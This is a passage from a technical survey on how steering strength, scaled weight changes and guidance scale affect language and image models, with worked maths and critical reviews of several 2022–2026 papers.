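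| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.353 | 0.675 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 0.821 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.925 | 0.994 |

The middle token gains at first and then loses, even though steering favours it throughout. Differentiating the formula for $p_\alpha$ shows why:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,p_\alpha(z\mid c)=p_\alpha(z\mid c)\,\big[M(z)-\bar M(\alpha)\big],$$

where $\bar M(\alpha)$ is the average of $M$ under the steered distribution. A token gains probability only while its $M$ is above average. The average starts at 0.7, so the middle token rises. But steering keeps moving probability toward the last token, which raises the average, and at $\alpha=0.46$ it passes 1. From there on the middle token falls.

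The position of the peak depends on the prompt, so a strength that is too high for one prompt can be too low for another. If the same three tokens had started with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the middle one would have peaked at $\alpha=1.9$.

### Tokens, concepts and prediction error

The first theorem of Taimeskhanov and colleagues extends this rise and fall, which they call a bump, to any number of tokens. The slope of $\bar M$ is the variance of $M$ under the steered distribution, which is positive, so $\bar M$ keeps increasing with strength. Each token's probability peaks once, when $\bar M$ passes that token's $M$, except that the tokens with the highest $M$ keep rising and those with the lowest keep falling. In their data, $M$ is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others, so off-target tokens peak at lower strengths than any target token.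 This suggests a useful middle range of strengths, in which off-target tokens are already becoming less likely and several target tokens still share the probability.

(A peak can lie at a negative $\alpha$, in which case ordinary positive steering only lowers that token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that target tokens peak at positive strengths for prompts outside the target concept, provided that the text rarely switches between concepts.)

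Their second theorem adds up the tokens of a concept. If $F(\alpha)$ is the concept's total probability, then

$$\log\frac{F(\alpha)}{1-F(\alpha)}=\log\frac{F(0)}{1-F(0)}+\int_0^\alpha\big[\bar M_{\text{in}}(t)-\bar M_{\text{out}}(t)\big]\,dt,$$

where the bracket is the gap between the average $M$ inside the concept and the average outside it. For the target concept the gap is always positive, so its probability keeps rising. A constant gap would give exactly the S-shaped logistic curve, or sigmoid. In the three-token example, with the last two tokens as the target concept, the gap grows from 1.4 toward 2, so the curve is close to a sigmoid.

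The sigmoid form is a weak prediction, because any curve that rises between 0 and 1 is the sigmoid of some increasing function. The stronger constraint is that the gap can't exceed the difference between the largest and smallest $M$, which limits how suddenly a concept can become dominant.

Most other concepts lose out. If a concept contains neither the highest nor the lowest value of $M$, its probability goes to zero under very strong steering in either direction. (Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this as a return to the unsteered value, but their formula gives zero.)

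The concept probability can also rise while the output loses variety. At $\alpha=3$ in the example, the target concept has 99.4 percent of the probability, and a single token accounts for 92.5 points of that. If the same token dominates at every step, the model repeats one word.

The third theorem concerns cross-entropy, the average of minus the log-probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next. Lower values mean better predictions. For small $\alpha$, steering raises cross-entropy by approximately

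$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha)\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j\pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(M),$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ in the training data and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ over the tokens that can follow it. There is no term in $\alpha$ itself because perfect training has already minimised the error, so a small step in either direction starts on level ground.

In the example the variance is 0.61, which gives an increase of $0.305\,\alpha^2$. At $\alpha=1$ this is 0.305, close to the exact value of 0.327. At $\alpha=3$ it is 2.75, while the exact value is 2.37.

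At low strength, the shift in a concept's log-odds is proportional to $\alpha$ and the degradation to $\alpha^2$, so halving the strength halves the effect but quarters the degradation. This makes a usable range plausible, and it fits Anthropic's accuracy curves, which were fairly flat around zero and steeper further out. It doesn't explain why 29 features shared one range, because that would require $M$ to vary by similar amounts for all of them.

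Some of the increase in cross-entropy is also harmless. Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts its training text, so any change in behaviour raises it, including the change the user wanted. For example, a model steered to be more cheerful will be worse at predicting gloomy text.

### Which assumptions carry the results

The exponential formula and the bump follow for any steering vector whenever the logits are linear in the steered activation. For a sparse-autoencoder feature, $M(z)$ would be the dot product of the feature's vector with the row of $W$ for token $z$.

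Perfect training also ties $M$ to word frequencies in the two sets of texts and removes the linear term from the cross-entropy. If the network is not optimal for the text in question, the cross-entropy can have a linear term, and a small push in one direction would then improve the network's predictions.

The claims about the target concept require $M$ to be positive for target tokens and at most zero for all others. These signs follow from the idealized data, in which a token's probability depends only on whether the context shares its concept. If those probabilities vary freely across contexts, some signs can flip. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that their main theorems still hold if one assumes the signs directly.

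The least realistic assumption is that each concept has its own words. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of tokens. The problem is smaller for joy, which has words like "happiness" and "laughter", than for honesty, which has hardly any words of its own.

### Very strong steering in a real transformer

A real transformer normalises its activations, so at very high strength it behaves differently from the simplified model. In the simplified model, the logits grow without limit, and one token ends up with nearly all the probability (unless several tie for the highest $M$). The cross-entropy also grows without limit, and in the three-token example it eventually rises by 1.3 for each further unit of $\alpha$.

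In a transformer, the added vector $\alpha v$ stays in the residual stream up to the last layer. The later blocks add their own updates, but each block normalises its input first, so the total of those updates, $R(\alpha)$, stays bounded however large $\alpha$ becomes. The final logits are

$$W\,\mathrm{LN}\big(h+\alpha v+R(\alpha)\big),\qquad \mathrm{LN}(x)=\sqrt d\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the activation. (The network also rescales each entry by a learned constant.) As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha v$ outweighs the other two terms, and dividing by the length leaves only its direction. The logits approach $W\,\mathrm{LN}(v)$, which does not depend on the prompt.

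Suppose two prompts have activations of length 10 that point in opposite directions, both at right angles to a steering vector of length 1. If we ignore the later blocks, the activations are 180 degrees apart without steering, 90 degrees apart at $\alpha=10$, and only 11 degrees apart at $\alpha=100$, so the model can then barely distinguish the prompts.

Once the output distribution stops changing, the cross-entropy also levels off. The model then predicts every token from the same distribution, so it can produce words related to the concept but can't build a sentence from them. The looping phrases that Luo and colleagues found must come from lower strengths, because repeating several words in order still requires the model to use the preceding text.

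The proof covers only the limit. At the moderate strengths that people use, $R(\alpha)$ may be at least as large as $\alpha v$, and there is no proof that the exponential formula is even approximately right. The simplified model also leaves out the damage caused when the later blocks receive activations unlike those from training.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore tested the predictions on eleven networks, from a one-layer model with nine million parameters to Qwen 3 with eight billion. They steered toward twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each concept, another language model wrote 500 texts expressing it. The contrasting set was usually 500 texts that the tested model generated from an empty prompt. They added the difference of means at every prompt position, usually at a middle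 layer.

To test for the bump, they followed the eight tokens with the highest probability at $\alpha=200$. Most had peaked at a lower strength, and a few rose throughout. Tokens selected this way are bound to rise at some point, so only the later fall is informative. They usually suited the concept, such as "murderous" and "terror" for evil, or "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. Steering at early layers also produced bumps, but often in unrelated words.

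The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens take over. In the simplified model, the tokens with the highest $M$ do. In real networks, this held for steering at the last layer but generally not at intermediate layers, where people usually steer. The blocks after the steered layer apparently change the ranking, so computing $M$ from two sets of texts isn't enough to predict which tokens will take over.

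To test the sigmoid prediction, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength and had a language model, Gemma 3 12B, judge whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped, and they describe the prediction as "more often true than false". It held better for joy than for lying, and less well for Llama 2 and for early layers. At some strengths the most probable token was a hyphen or a full stop, and the concept disappeared from the output until $\alpha$ rose further.

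The judge caused another departure. When they steered a small Gemma model toward evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from the judge counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter instruction with examples removed most of this rise, which is a reasonable fix, but they made it after seeing the curve. The original instruction also accepted any related word, even in text that made no sense, so a model repeating "murderous" would have scored perfectly. These curves show when a concept appears but don't measure whether the text is usable.

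Cross-entropy gave the clearest results. On a million tokens of web text, it was lowest near $\alpha=0$ for every model, rose in a U shape on either side, and leveled off at large strengths in both directions. MMLU accuracy also declined with steering toward evil, in line with what Anthropic had found with sparse-autoencoder features.

### When the right output depends on the question

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reached a similar sigmoid by another route. They assume that a linear classifier could read a concept from the activation. Adding $\alpha v$ then shifts the concept's log-odds by a fixed amount per unit of $\alpha$. Examples in the prompt shift them too, with diminishing returns, so that

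$$\text{log-odds}=a\,\alpha+b+\gamma N^{\kappa},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $\kappa$ is less than 1, and all four constants come from fitting the formula to data.

The tests used personas such as psychopathy and narcissism. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions answered in character, followed by a yes-or-no question about whether the model would make a new statement. On Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The effects of the prompt and the steering add up, so a prompt that already leans toward the persona needs less steering. Near the threshold, a small change in either one flips the model's answers.

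The fit holds only over a limited range, from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for two others. Beyond that range, the share of answers that matched the persona returned to 50 percent, even after many examples. Bigelow and colleagues take this as a breakdown of the linear picture. The prompt-independent limit would also produce 50 percent, because the in-character answer was yes for half of the statements and no for the other half, so a model that gives the same answer to every question matches the persona half the time.

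This limits where the sigmoid result applies. A model can produce joyful words whatever the question, so the measured presence of joy can stay high long after the text has become incoherent. A persona's answers and honest answers both depend on the question, so increasing the steering strength first produces them and then destroys them. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found a similar rise and fall when steering models to resolve conflicts in their knowledge, with the number of revised answers peaking at an intermediate strength.

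### Choosing the strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose choosing $\alpha$ in two steps:

1. Find $\alpha_\star$, the largest strength before the model clearly degenerates. The signs are that a few tokens take nearly all the probability, or that different prompts give almost the same output.
2. Between 0 and $\alpha_\star$, choose the strength at which the concept appears most often while the loss of quality stays within a set budget, such as a maximum increase in cross-entropy.

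Finding $\alpha_\star$ still requires a search, because no formula gives it in advance. The search relies on spotting a symptom, as does the rule by Chidambaram and colleagues for images, which is based on samples that swing past their class. Both symptoms are quick to check, because a program needs only the next-token probabilities for a varied set of prompts and doesn't have to generate and grade whole answers.

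The quadratic law could shorten the second step by letting one measure the increase in cross-entropy at a single small strength and extrapolate. In the three-token example, a budget of 0.1 gives $\alpha=\sqrt{0.1/0.305}=0.57$, which raises the target concept from 50 to 70 percent. The exact increase in cross-entropy at that strength is 0.106, slightly over budget. On a real network, one would need to check the extrapolation, since the law holds only for strengths near zero.

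A strength limit found this way, such as Anthropic's 5, applies only to the model and steering method it was measured on. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) raised the strength until the output became corrupted and recorded the highest usable value. For a Llama model, this was 3 when steering every token, 5 when steering every token of the prompt, and 80 when steering only the prompt's last token. Activations also differ in length between models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers models toward or away from sycophancy, tries strengths up to 5,000 on Gemma but only 500 on Qwen, whose activations are shorter at the steered layer.

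*Playing Devil's Advocate* selects a strength without the first step. It tunes the strength on half of the questions, so that the choice doesn't inflate the results on the other half, and picks the strength whose effect differs most from that of random vectors. It flags settings where the model has broken down but does not use the flag when choosing, whereas the two-step rule would exclude those settings before comparing the rest.

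## Scaling changes to weights and activations on one axis

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and that change can be multiplied by a number, just as a steering vector can. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) scaled weight changes from fine-tuning, small trained adapters and steering vectors, and measured all three in the same way. All three made the target behaviour more likely at first but damaged the output when the multiplier was large. They attribute the damage to activations moving off-manifold, and fitted a formula based on that idea to their measurements.

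### Each change as an added activation

Much of a transformer consists of linear layers, which multiply an input vector $x$ by a matrix $W$ and add a constant vector $b$. If fine-tuning changes these by $\Delta W$ and $\Delta b$, scaling the change by $m$ gives

$$(W+m\,\Delta W)\,x+(b+m\,\Delta b)=\underbrace{Wx+b}_{\text{original output}}+\;m\,(\Delta W\,x+\Delta b).$$

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model with fewer trainable parameters by training two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ and using their product as $\Delta W$. A steering vector changes only the constant term, and its multiplier $m$ is the steering strength $\alpha$.

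| Change | Term added to the activation | Same for every input? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights | $m(\Delta W\,x+\Delta b)$ | No |
| LoRA | $m\,BA\,x$ | No |
| Steering vector | $m\,\Delta b$ | Yes |

The simplest LoRA, where $B$ is one column and $A$ is one row, lies between the other two. It adds the same direction $B$ to every token, scaled by the number $Ax$, which can differ for each token.

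The equation is exact for one layer. If fine-tuning changes two linear layers in a row, their combined output contains the term $m^2\,\Delta W_2\,\Delta W_1\,x$, and more layers add higher powers of $m$. Xu and colleagues changed a single layer in each model, so the added term was proportional to $m$. This makes it less surprising that the three kinds of change produced similar curves. Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes every layer, might behave differently.

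### Preference and utility

When a strongly steered model writes nonsense, a judge who reads the text can't tell whether the model still leans toward the target behaviour. Xu and colleagues therefore measured the leaning and the damage separately. For each question $q$ they took a pair of matched answers, $A_+$ with the target behaviour and $A_-$ with its opposite. For a restaurant review, these might be one sentence of praise and one of complaint. They then computed the probability that the model assigns to each answer, without letting it write anything, and combined the two probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$ into two log-odds:

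$$\text{preference}=\log\frac{P_+}{P_-},\qquad \text{utility}=\log\frac{P_++P_-}{1-P_+-P_-}.$$

Suppose the model gives the praise a probability of 0.03 and the complaint 0.01. The preference log-odds are $\log 3=1.10$, and the utility log-odds are $\log(0.04/0.96)=-3.18$. Steering toward praise changes the probabilities to 0.018 and 0.002. The preference log-odds double to $\log 9=2.20$, while the utility log-odds fall to $\log(0.02/0.98)=-3.89$. The praise is now nine times as likely as the complaint, but it is less likely than it was before steering.

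Utility is a rough measure of competence because it counts every output except the two answers as failure. In the example, 96 percent of the probability counts as failure before any steering, although much of it may belong to other good reviews. The measure makes more sense for yes-or-no questions, where the two answers cover nearly every sensible reply. To compare answers of different lengths, Xu and colleagues optionally use the average log-probability per token, which can make the formula undefined. For example, if both answers average a probability of 0.6 per token, the sum is 1.2, and log-odds don't exist for values above 1.

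### The measured curves

The experiments used Gemma-2-9B-IT from Google, changed at layer 20, and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from Alibaba, changed at layer 14. There were three datasets:

- Psychopathy, a test of personality (500 training questions and 100 test questions);
- PowerSeeking, which has open-ended questions (500 and 200);
- AxBench, a benchmark for steering toward concepts, from which they took ten concepts (64 and 8 questions for each).

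Xu and colleagues trained every kind of change with both supervised fine-tuning and RePS, an existing method that learns from preferences between answers. They also included the difference-of-means vector, which needs no training.

Preference rose roughly linearly for small multipliers, as Bigelow and colleagues had found, and then flattened. Utility was highest near $m=0$, fell on both sides and eventually levelled off. In some runs, a small multiplier raised utility slightly, which is possible under the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues when training is imperfect.

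*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found a different shape, in which the trait becomes more visible up to some strength and then fades. The two results are compatible if visible traits require both preference and utility. By the definitions above,

$$P_+=(P_++P_-)\times\frac{P_+}{P_++P_-}.$$

Once the second factor has levelled off, a further decline in the first lowers $P_+$, the probability of a usable answer with the trait. $P_+$ therefore rises and then falls, but the preference curve alone does not show the fall.

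### A validity factor

To explain the curves, Xu and colleagues assume that ordinary activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, and that the later layers handle an activation less reliably the farther it is from that surface. They represent this reliability by a validity factor between 0 and 1:

$$D(m)=\Big(1+\frac{(m-m_0)^2}{L}\Big)^{-p}.$$

Here $m_0$ is the multiplier at which the activation's path meets the surface, $L$ sets how far the activation can move before validity drops, and $p$ sets how fast validity then decays. Each parameter has one value for positive $m$ and another for negative $m$, because models often respond differently in the two directions. With $m_0=0$, $L=4$ and $p=1$, validity is 0.8 at $m=1$, 0.5 at $m=2$ and 0.2 at $m=4$.

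Steering moves the activation along the preference direction, but lost validity weakens the effect. Utility has no such gain, only the loss:

$$\text{preference}=(a\,m+\beta)\,D(m)+c,\qquad \text{utility}=\beta'\,D'(m)+c'.$$

Xu and colleagues chose this form of $D$ because it is smooth and decays slowly. It is also very flexible. With $a=1$, $\beta=c=0$ and the same $m_0$ and $L$ as before, preference takes three quite different shapes depending on $p$:

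| $m$ | $p=0.25$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 1.79 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 4.43 | 1.96 | 0.38 |

The first column keeps growing, the second levels off toward 2, and the third peaks and then falls toward zero. The formula could therefore have fitted almost any experimental outcome.

### What the fits show

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted curve accounts for. It was at least 0.95 for 36 of the 42 preference curves, with a low of 0.83, and at least 0.96 for all 42 utility curves. But the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers and the utility formula eight, and requiring the two halves to meet at $m=0$ removes only one from each. Formulas this flexible should fit nearly any smooth curve with one bend on each side. Xu and colleagues did not compare them with equally flexible alternatives, so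 the high $R^2$ values show that the curves are regular but provide little evidence about why they bend.

A stricter test would use one validity factor for both curves. If the same loss of validity causes both effects, the decay fitted to utility should also predict where preference bends, which would leave only $a$, $\beta$ and $c$ to adjust. Xu and colleagues gave each curve its own decay. They also inferred $m_0$, $L$ and $p$ from the curves without measuring how far the activations had moved from their usual region. (Direct evidence on that geometry belongs to a later case.)

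The flattening also has a simpler explanation. Once the added term is very large, normalisation stops a transformer's output from changing, so both log-odds level off whether or not there is a surface for the activations to leave. The limit for a weight change still depends on the prompt, because $\Delta W\,x$ does, while the limit for a steering vector does not.

Xu and colleagues also fitted curves to the training questions and used them unchanged to predict results on test questions. For steering vectors, the utility predictions had an $R^2$ of at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases. Preference was harder to predict. On AxBench, its $R^2$ was between 0.65 and 0.80 for steering vectors, between −0.56 and 0.74 for LoRA, and between −12.03 and −1.16 for fine-tuned weights. A negative value means the curve predicts worse than a flat line at the average. At −12.03, the curve's squared error is about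 thirteen times that of the flat line.

Xu and colleagues suggest that changes which depend on the input are more sensitive to the choice of questions. Memorisation may also contribute, because the training questions used to fit the curves were also used to train the interventions, and a weight matrix has thousands of times as many numbers as a steering vector in which to store particular answers. In either case, a limit calculated from one set of questions may not hold for another.

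*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports the same practical problem after measuring, for seven behaviours and four models, how much steering can change behaviour before the model loses a fixed amount of ability. The usable range depended on the behaviour, direction, layer and model. A strength that looks safe on the data used to choose it can fail on new data.

### Training for preference and utility together

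Xu and colleagues used the two measures to design a training method called SPLIT, which works for all three kinds of change. Write $\mathcal L_+=-\log P_+$ and $\mathcal L_-=-\log P_-$ for the losses on the two answers. SPLIT minimises

$$\lambda_+\mathcal L_++\lambda_-\mathcal L_-+\gamma\,\max\big(0,\;\theta-(\mathcal L_--\mathcal L_+)\big).$$

The first two terms protect utility by keeping both answers probable, including the one without the target behaviour. The difference $\mathcal L_--\mathcal L_+$ equals the preference log-odds, so the last term pushes preference up only until it reaches the margin $\theta$. With $\theta=2$, a pair with a preference of 1.10 adds a penalty of $0.9\gamma$, and a pair at 2.20 adds none.

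On AxBench, the language model GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three scores is low if any one of them is low:

| Model and change | Supervised fine-tuning | RePS | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, weights | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.62 |
| Gemma, LoRA | 1.52 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| Gemma, vector | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
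| Qwen, weights | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Qwen, vector | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

SPLIT clearly beats supervised fine-tuning in most rows, but it improves substantially on RePS in only two. The AxBench test has 80 questions, so the gain of 0.009 for Qwen's steering vector is less than one point in total across all the answers. The untrained difference-of-means vector scored much lower, at 1.06 on Gemma and 1.00 on Qwen, so training a vector seems to matter more than the choice among the better training methods.

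SPLIT's success is not evidence for the validity factor. Its loss has no term for distance from ordinary activations, and someone could have designed it without the validity factor in mind, just to raise preference without losing fluency. The scores also don't show whether a change trained with SPLIT tolerates a larger multiplier.

### Arithmetic on weights

Scaling a weight change predates this experiment. Xu and colleagues cite Fierro and Roger's *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* (2025) for their multipliers, and Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues added and subtracted weight changes, which they call task vectors, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones, $\tau=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}$, and the edited model has weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}+m\tau$. Setting $m=1$ gives the fine-tuned model,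 and a negative $m$ moves the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised its share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 57 percent. Subtracting a multiple of that task vector from the original model lowered the share from 4.8 to 0.8 percent and raised perplexity on ordinary text from 16.4 to 16.9. The perplexity increase was small partly because they chose the largest multiplier that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. A random weight change of the same length altered neither toxicity nor perplexity.

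"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested multipliers only up to 1, both for adding task vectors and for subtracting them. When task vectors were added to combine skills, values between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best. These results are evidence that moderate multipliers work, but they don't cover the range where strong steering fails.

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers. It extended the weight change from the first 300 training steps in a straight line. Scores on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, improved until the extrapolation reached about step 900 ($m=3$), then declined. Tripling a weight change can thus reduce the training needed, at least for this model and task.

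The decline can occur even when activations stay within their usual region. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) extrapolated linearly from the first 75 steps of a similar run and compared the result with the weights produced by further training. Because real training changes direction, the farther the paper extrapolated, the more the predicted change differed from the real one in direction and overshot it in length.

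*LoX* (2025) extrapolated the weight change from safety training and found that extending only its few largest components harmed output quality less than extending all of it. The smaller components may be mostly noise, which scaling the whole change also amplifies.

Short tests can miss the damage from strong steering. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), doubling an alignment adjustment from its normal strength barely changed the score for the first reply in a conversation, from 8.56 to 8.51, but lowered the score for the second reply from 7.39 to 7.06.

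### When a weight change acts like a steering vector

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) showed that small changes to weights and small changes to activations have matching effects on a transformer's layers, up to errors that grow with the square of the change. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz et al., 2026) used this kind of approximation to turn a weight change into a steering vector, by computing how fast each activation changes as $m$ increases from zero and averaging that rate over many prompts.

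The conversion has two sources of error. At a fixed layer, the actual activation follows a curve as $m$ grows, while the steering vector follows its initial straight line. Kunda and colleagues bound the gap by a term of the form

$$\tfrac12\,K\,m^2,$$

where $K$ is a measure of how sharply the activation's path can bend. Tripling the multiplier can therefore make the bound nine times as large, or more if the path bends more sharply farther out. The second error comes from averaging, since the same weight change moves different prompts in different directions. It is present even at small multipliers.

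Nonlinear effects are not always harmful. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced image models with linear approximations of themselves. Adding task vectors worked less well in the approximations than in the original models, though subtracting them worked better.

### Reinforcement learning as a constant push

Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of the link between weights and steering in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. They studied image-generating diffusion models built from transformer blocks, after reinforcement learning had improved the models' images. They froze the original model and added constant vectors to the output of its blocks, the same for every prompt and token. They fitted these vectors to reproduce the tuned model's predictions, without using the reward.

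On six image models, the vectors recovered 90.0 to 96.3 percent of the improvement in reward. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they contained 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the tuned model's LoRA. One set of constants also helped the model render whatever words were specified in the prompt. The constants can't contain those words, but they change how image tokens use information from the prompt. When Meral and colleagues restored the original text information where the image tokens use it, only about a fifth of the improvement in text rendering remained.

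The average activation change, which is the usual steering vector, recovered much less of the gain, 61 percent on PickScore (a measure of human preference) and 21.5 percent on text rendering. Lengthening the averaged vectors to match the fitted ones raised these to 79 and 58 percent. So the averaged vectors were too weak, and for text they also pointed in the wrong direction. In language models too, some of the harm blamed on high strength may come from steering strongly in a poor direction.

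The result does not hold for every kind of training. When supervised fine-tuning taught a model the faces of six invented people, constant vectors recovered 68 to 83 percent of the gain in likeness, while a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered 81 to 91 percent.

These experiments add strong evidence that a trained weight change can act much like a constant push, but almost none about strong pushes, because the main results all use $\alpha=1$. The closest they come to testing higher strength is a side effect of guidance. At $\omega=3.5$, the conditional and unconditional predictions have weights of 4.5 and −3.5, so vectors added to both largely cancel. Removing them from the unconditional prediction increased the net push and raised the PickScore gain from 1.42 to 1.50, so somewhat stronger steering apparently did not hurt that reward.

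At normal strength, the PickScore vectors reduced variety among images for the same prompt to 52 percent of its original level, almost the same as in the tuned model. Variation in colour fell to 54 percent. Strong guidance also reduces variety, but it makes colours more vivid, so the two methods probably damage images in different ways.

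## Rotating a representation instead of extending it

In latent diffusion models, strong guidance makes the compressed code, or latent, longer and the final colours more vivid. A latent's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Angle Domain Guidance* rotates the predicted latent toward the caption and limits how much its length can grow. Researchers who steer language models have similarly proposed rotating the activation instead of adding a vector to it. Both methods work at higher strengths than plain extrapolation, but a large enough rotation ruins the output even when the length stays normal.

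### Longer latents and stronger colours

*Angle Domain Guidance* measured the latents that Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced for 100 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. The latents' average norm and the images' saturation both rose with the guidance scale.

The paper explains the growth with a theorem about surface classes. It models the data as several Gaussian classes with the same spread. A class is a surface class if a flat boundary through its centre leaves all the other centres strictly on one side. If four classes sit at the corners of a square and a fifth sits in the middle, only the four at the corners are surface classes. Let $w$ point outward from the boundary, away from the other centres. The theorem is that a guided sample for a surface class ends farther along $w$ than an unguided sample that starts from the same noise.

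The proof looks at the extra push that guidance adds. Up to a positive factor that depends on the noise level, it is

$$\omega\sum_c q_c\,(\mu_*-\mu_c),$$

where $\mu_*$ is the centre of the target class, $\mu_c$ the centre of another class, and $q_c$ the probability that the noisy sample came from that other class. With two classes this is the push that Chidambaram and colleagues studied. For a surface class, every difference $\mu_*-\mu_c$ has a positive component along $w$, so guidance pushes outward throughout sampling.

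The paper calls this result norm amplification, but the result concerns position along $w$, while the norm is distance from zero. If two classes sat at 5 and 10 on a line, guidance toward the class at 5 would move samples closer to zero and reduce their norm. Latents are roughly centred on zero, so moving outward usually does increase their norm. The theorem also gives only the sign of the shift. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues found that its size can become negligible in high dimensions, at least with two classes and exact scores. The growth measured in Stable Diffusion is therefore better evidence for the problem than the theorem is.

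### Turning the predicted image

At each step, the algorithm in *Angle Domain Guidance* predicts the clean latent with the caption, $\hat x_c$, and without it, $\hat x_\varnothing$. It measures the angle $\gamma$ between the two predictions, multiplies it by $\omega$, and caps the result at $\pi/3$, or 60 degrees:

$$\gamma_\omega=\min(\omega\gamma,\;\pi/3).$$

The sampler then continues with

$$\hat x=\cos(\gamma_\omega)\,\hat x_c+\frac{\sin(\gamma_\omega)}{\sin\gamma}\,\big(\hat x_c-\mathrm{proj}_{\hat x_\varnothing}\hat x_c\big).$$

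The bracket is the part of $\hat x_c$ at right angles to the uncaptioned prediction. Dividing it by $\sin\gamma$ makes it as long as $\hat x_c$. This is not an exact rotation, because the bracket is not quite at right angles to $\hat x_c$ itself. The length of the result is

$$\lVert\hat x\rVert=\lVert\hat x_c\rVert\sqrt{1+\sin(2\gamma_\omega)\sin\gamma}\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\lVert\hat x_c\rVert.$$

Suppose the two predictions are equally long and 10 degrees apart. The table compares plain guidance with the angular version, giving each result's angle from $\hat x_\varnothing$ and its length relative to $\hat x_c$:

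| $\omega$ | Angle, plain | Length, plain | Angle, angular | Length, angular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49° | 1.38 | 54° | 1.08 |
| 14 | 73° | 2.72 | 63° | 1.07 |

At $\omega=5$ the two methods point in nearly the same direction, and the main difference is that plain guidance makes the latent 38 percent longer. The correction by Sadat and colleagues shrinks the part of the push parallel to the prediction. This slows the growth but doesn't stop it, because a push at right angles also lengthens a vector.

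The main test used 10,000 COCO captions and ten sampling steps per image. ImageReward is a score from a network trained to predict human preferences, and higher is better.

| $\omega$ | ImageReward, plain | ImageReward, Sadat and colleagues | ImageReward, angular | FID, plain | FID, Sadat and colleagues | FID, angular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.4 |
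| 3 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 16.9 | 17.2 | 17.1 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| 9 | −0.14 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 16.6 |
| 14 | −0.66 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 20.3 | 16.1 | 16.8 |

The main benefit of angular guidance is a wider range of usable scales. Its output quality hardly deteriorates between $\omega=5$ and $\omega=14$, while that of plain guidance collapses. With each method at its best scale, angular guidance scored only slightly higher on ImageReward than the correction by Sadat and colleagues (0.970 against 0.966), and its FID was worse.

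Some of that range comes directly from the cap. With predictions 10 degrees apart, the cap takes effect at $\omega=6$, so a nominal scale of 14 is no stronger than 6 in that step. Using few sampling steps also makes plain guidance look worse, as Jin, Shi and Gu found. With 25 steps on the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 at $\omega=7$, ImageReward was 0.467 for angular guidance and 0.399 for plain guidance, and FID was 16.6 for both.

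An ablation at $\omega=7$ on Stable Diffusion 3.5 is more informative about the cause. Without the cap, ImageReward fell from 0.970 to −0.782 and FID rose from 16.7 to 28.6, even though the $\sqrt2$ bound on length still held at every step. Past 90 degrees the cosine is negative, so the formula subtracts the captioned prediction. Forcing the predicted latent to keep exactly the length of $\hat x_c$ made almost no difference. Controlling the length was clearly not enough to protect the images. (The paper did not test the reverse case, a capped angle with uncontrolled length.)

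*Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) also treats saturation as an off-manifold effect, but derives its correction from the requirement that a sampler neither create nor destroy probability.

### Adding a vector turns and lengthens

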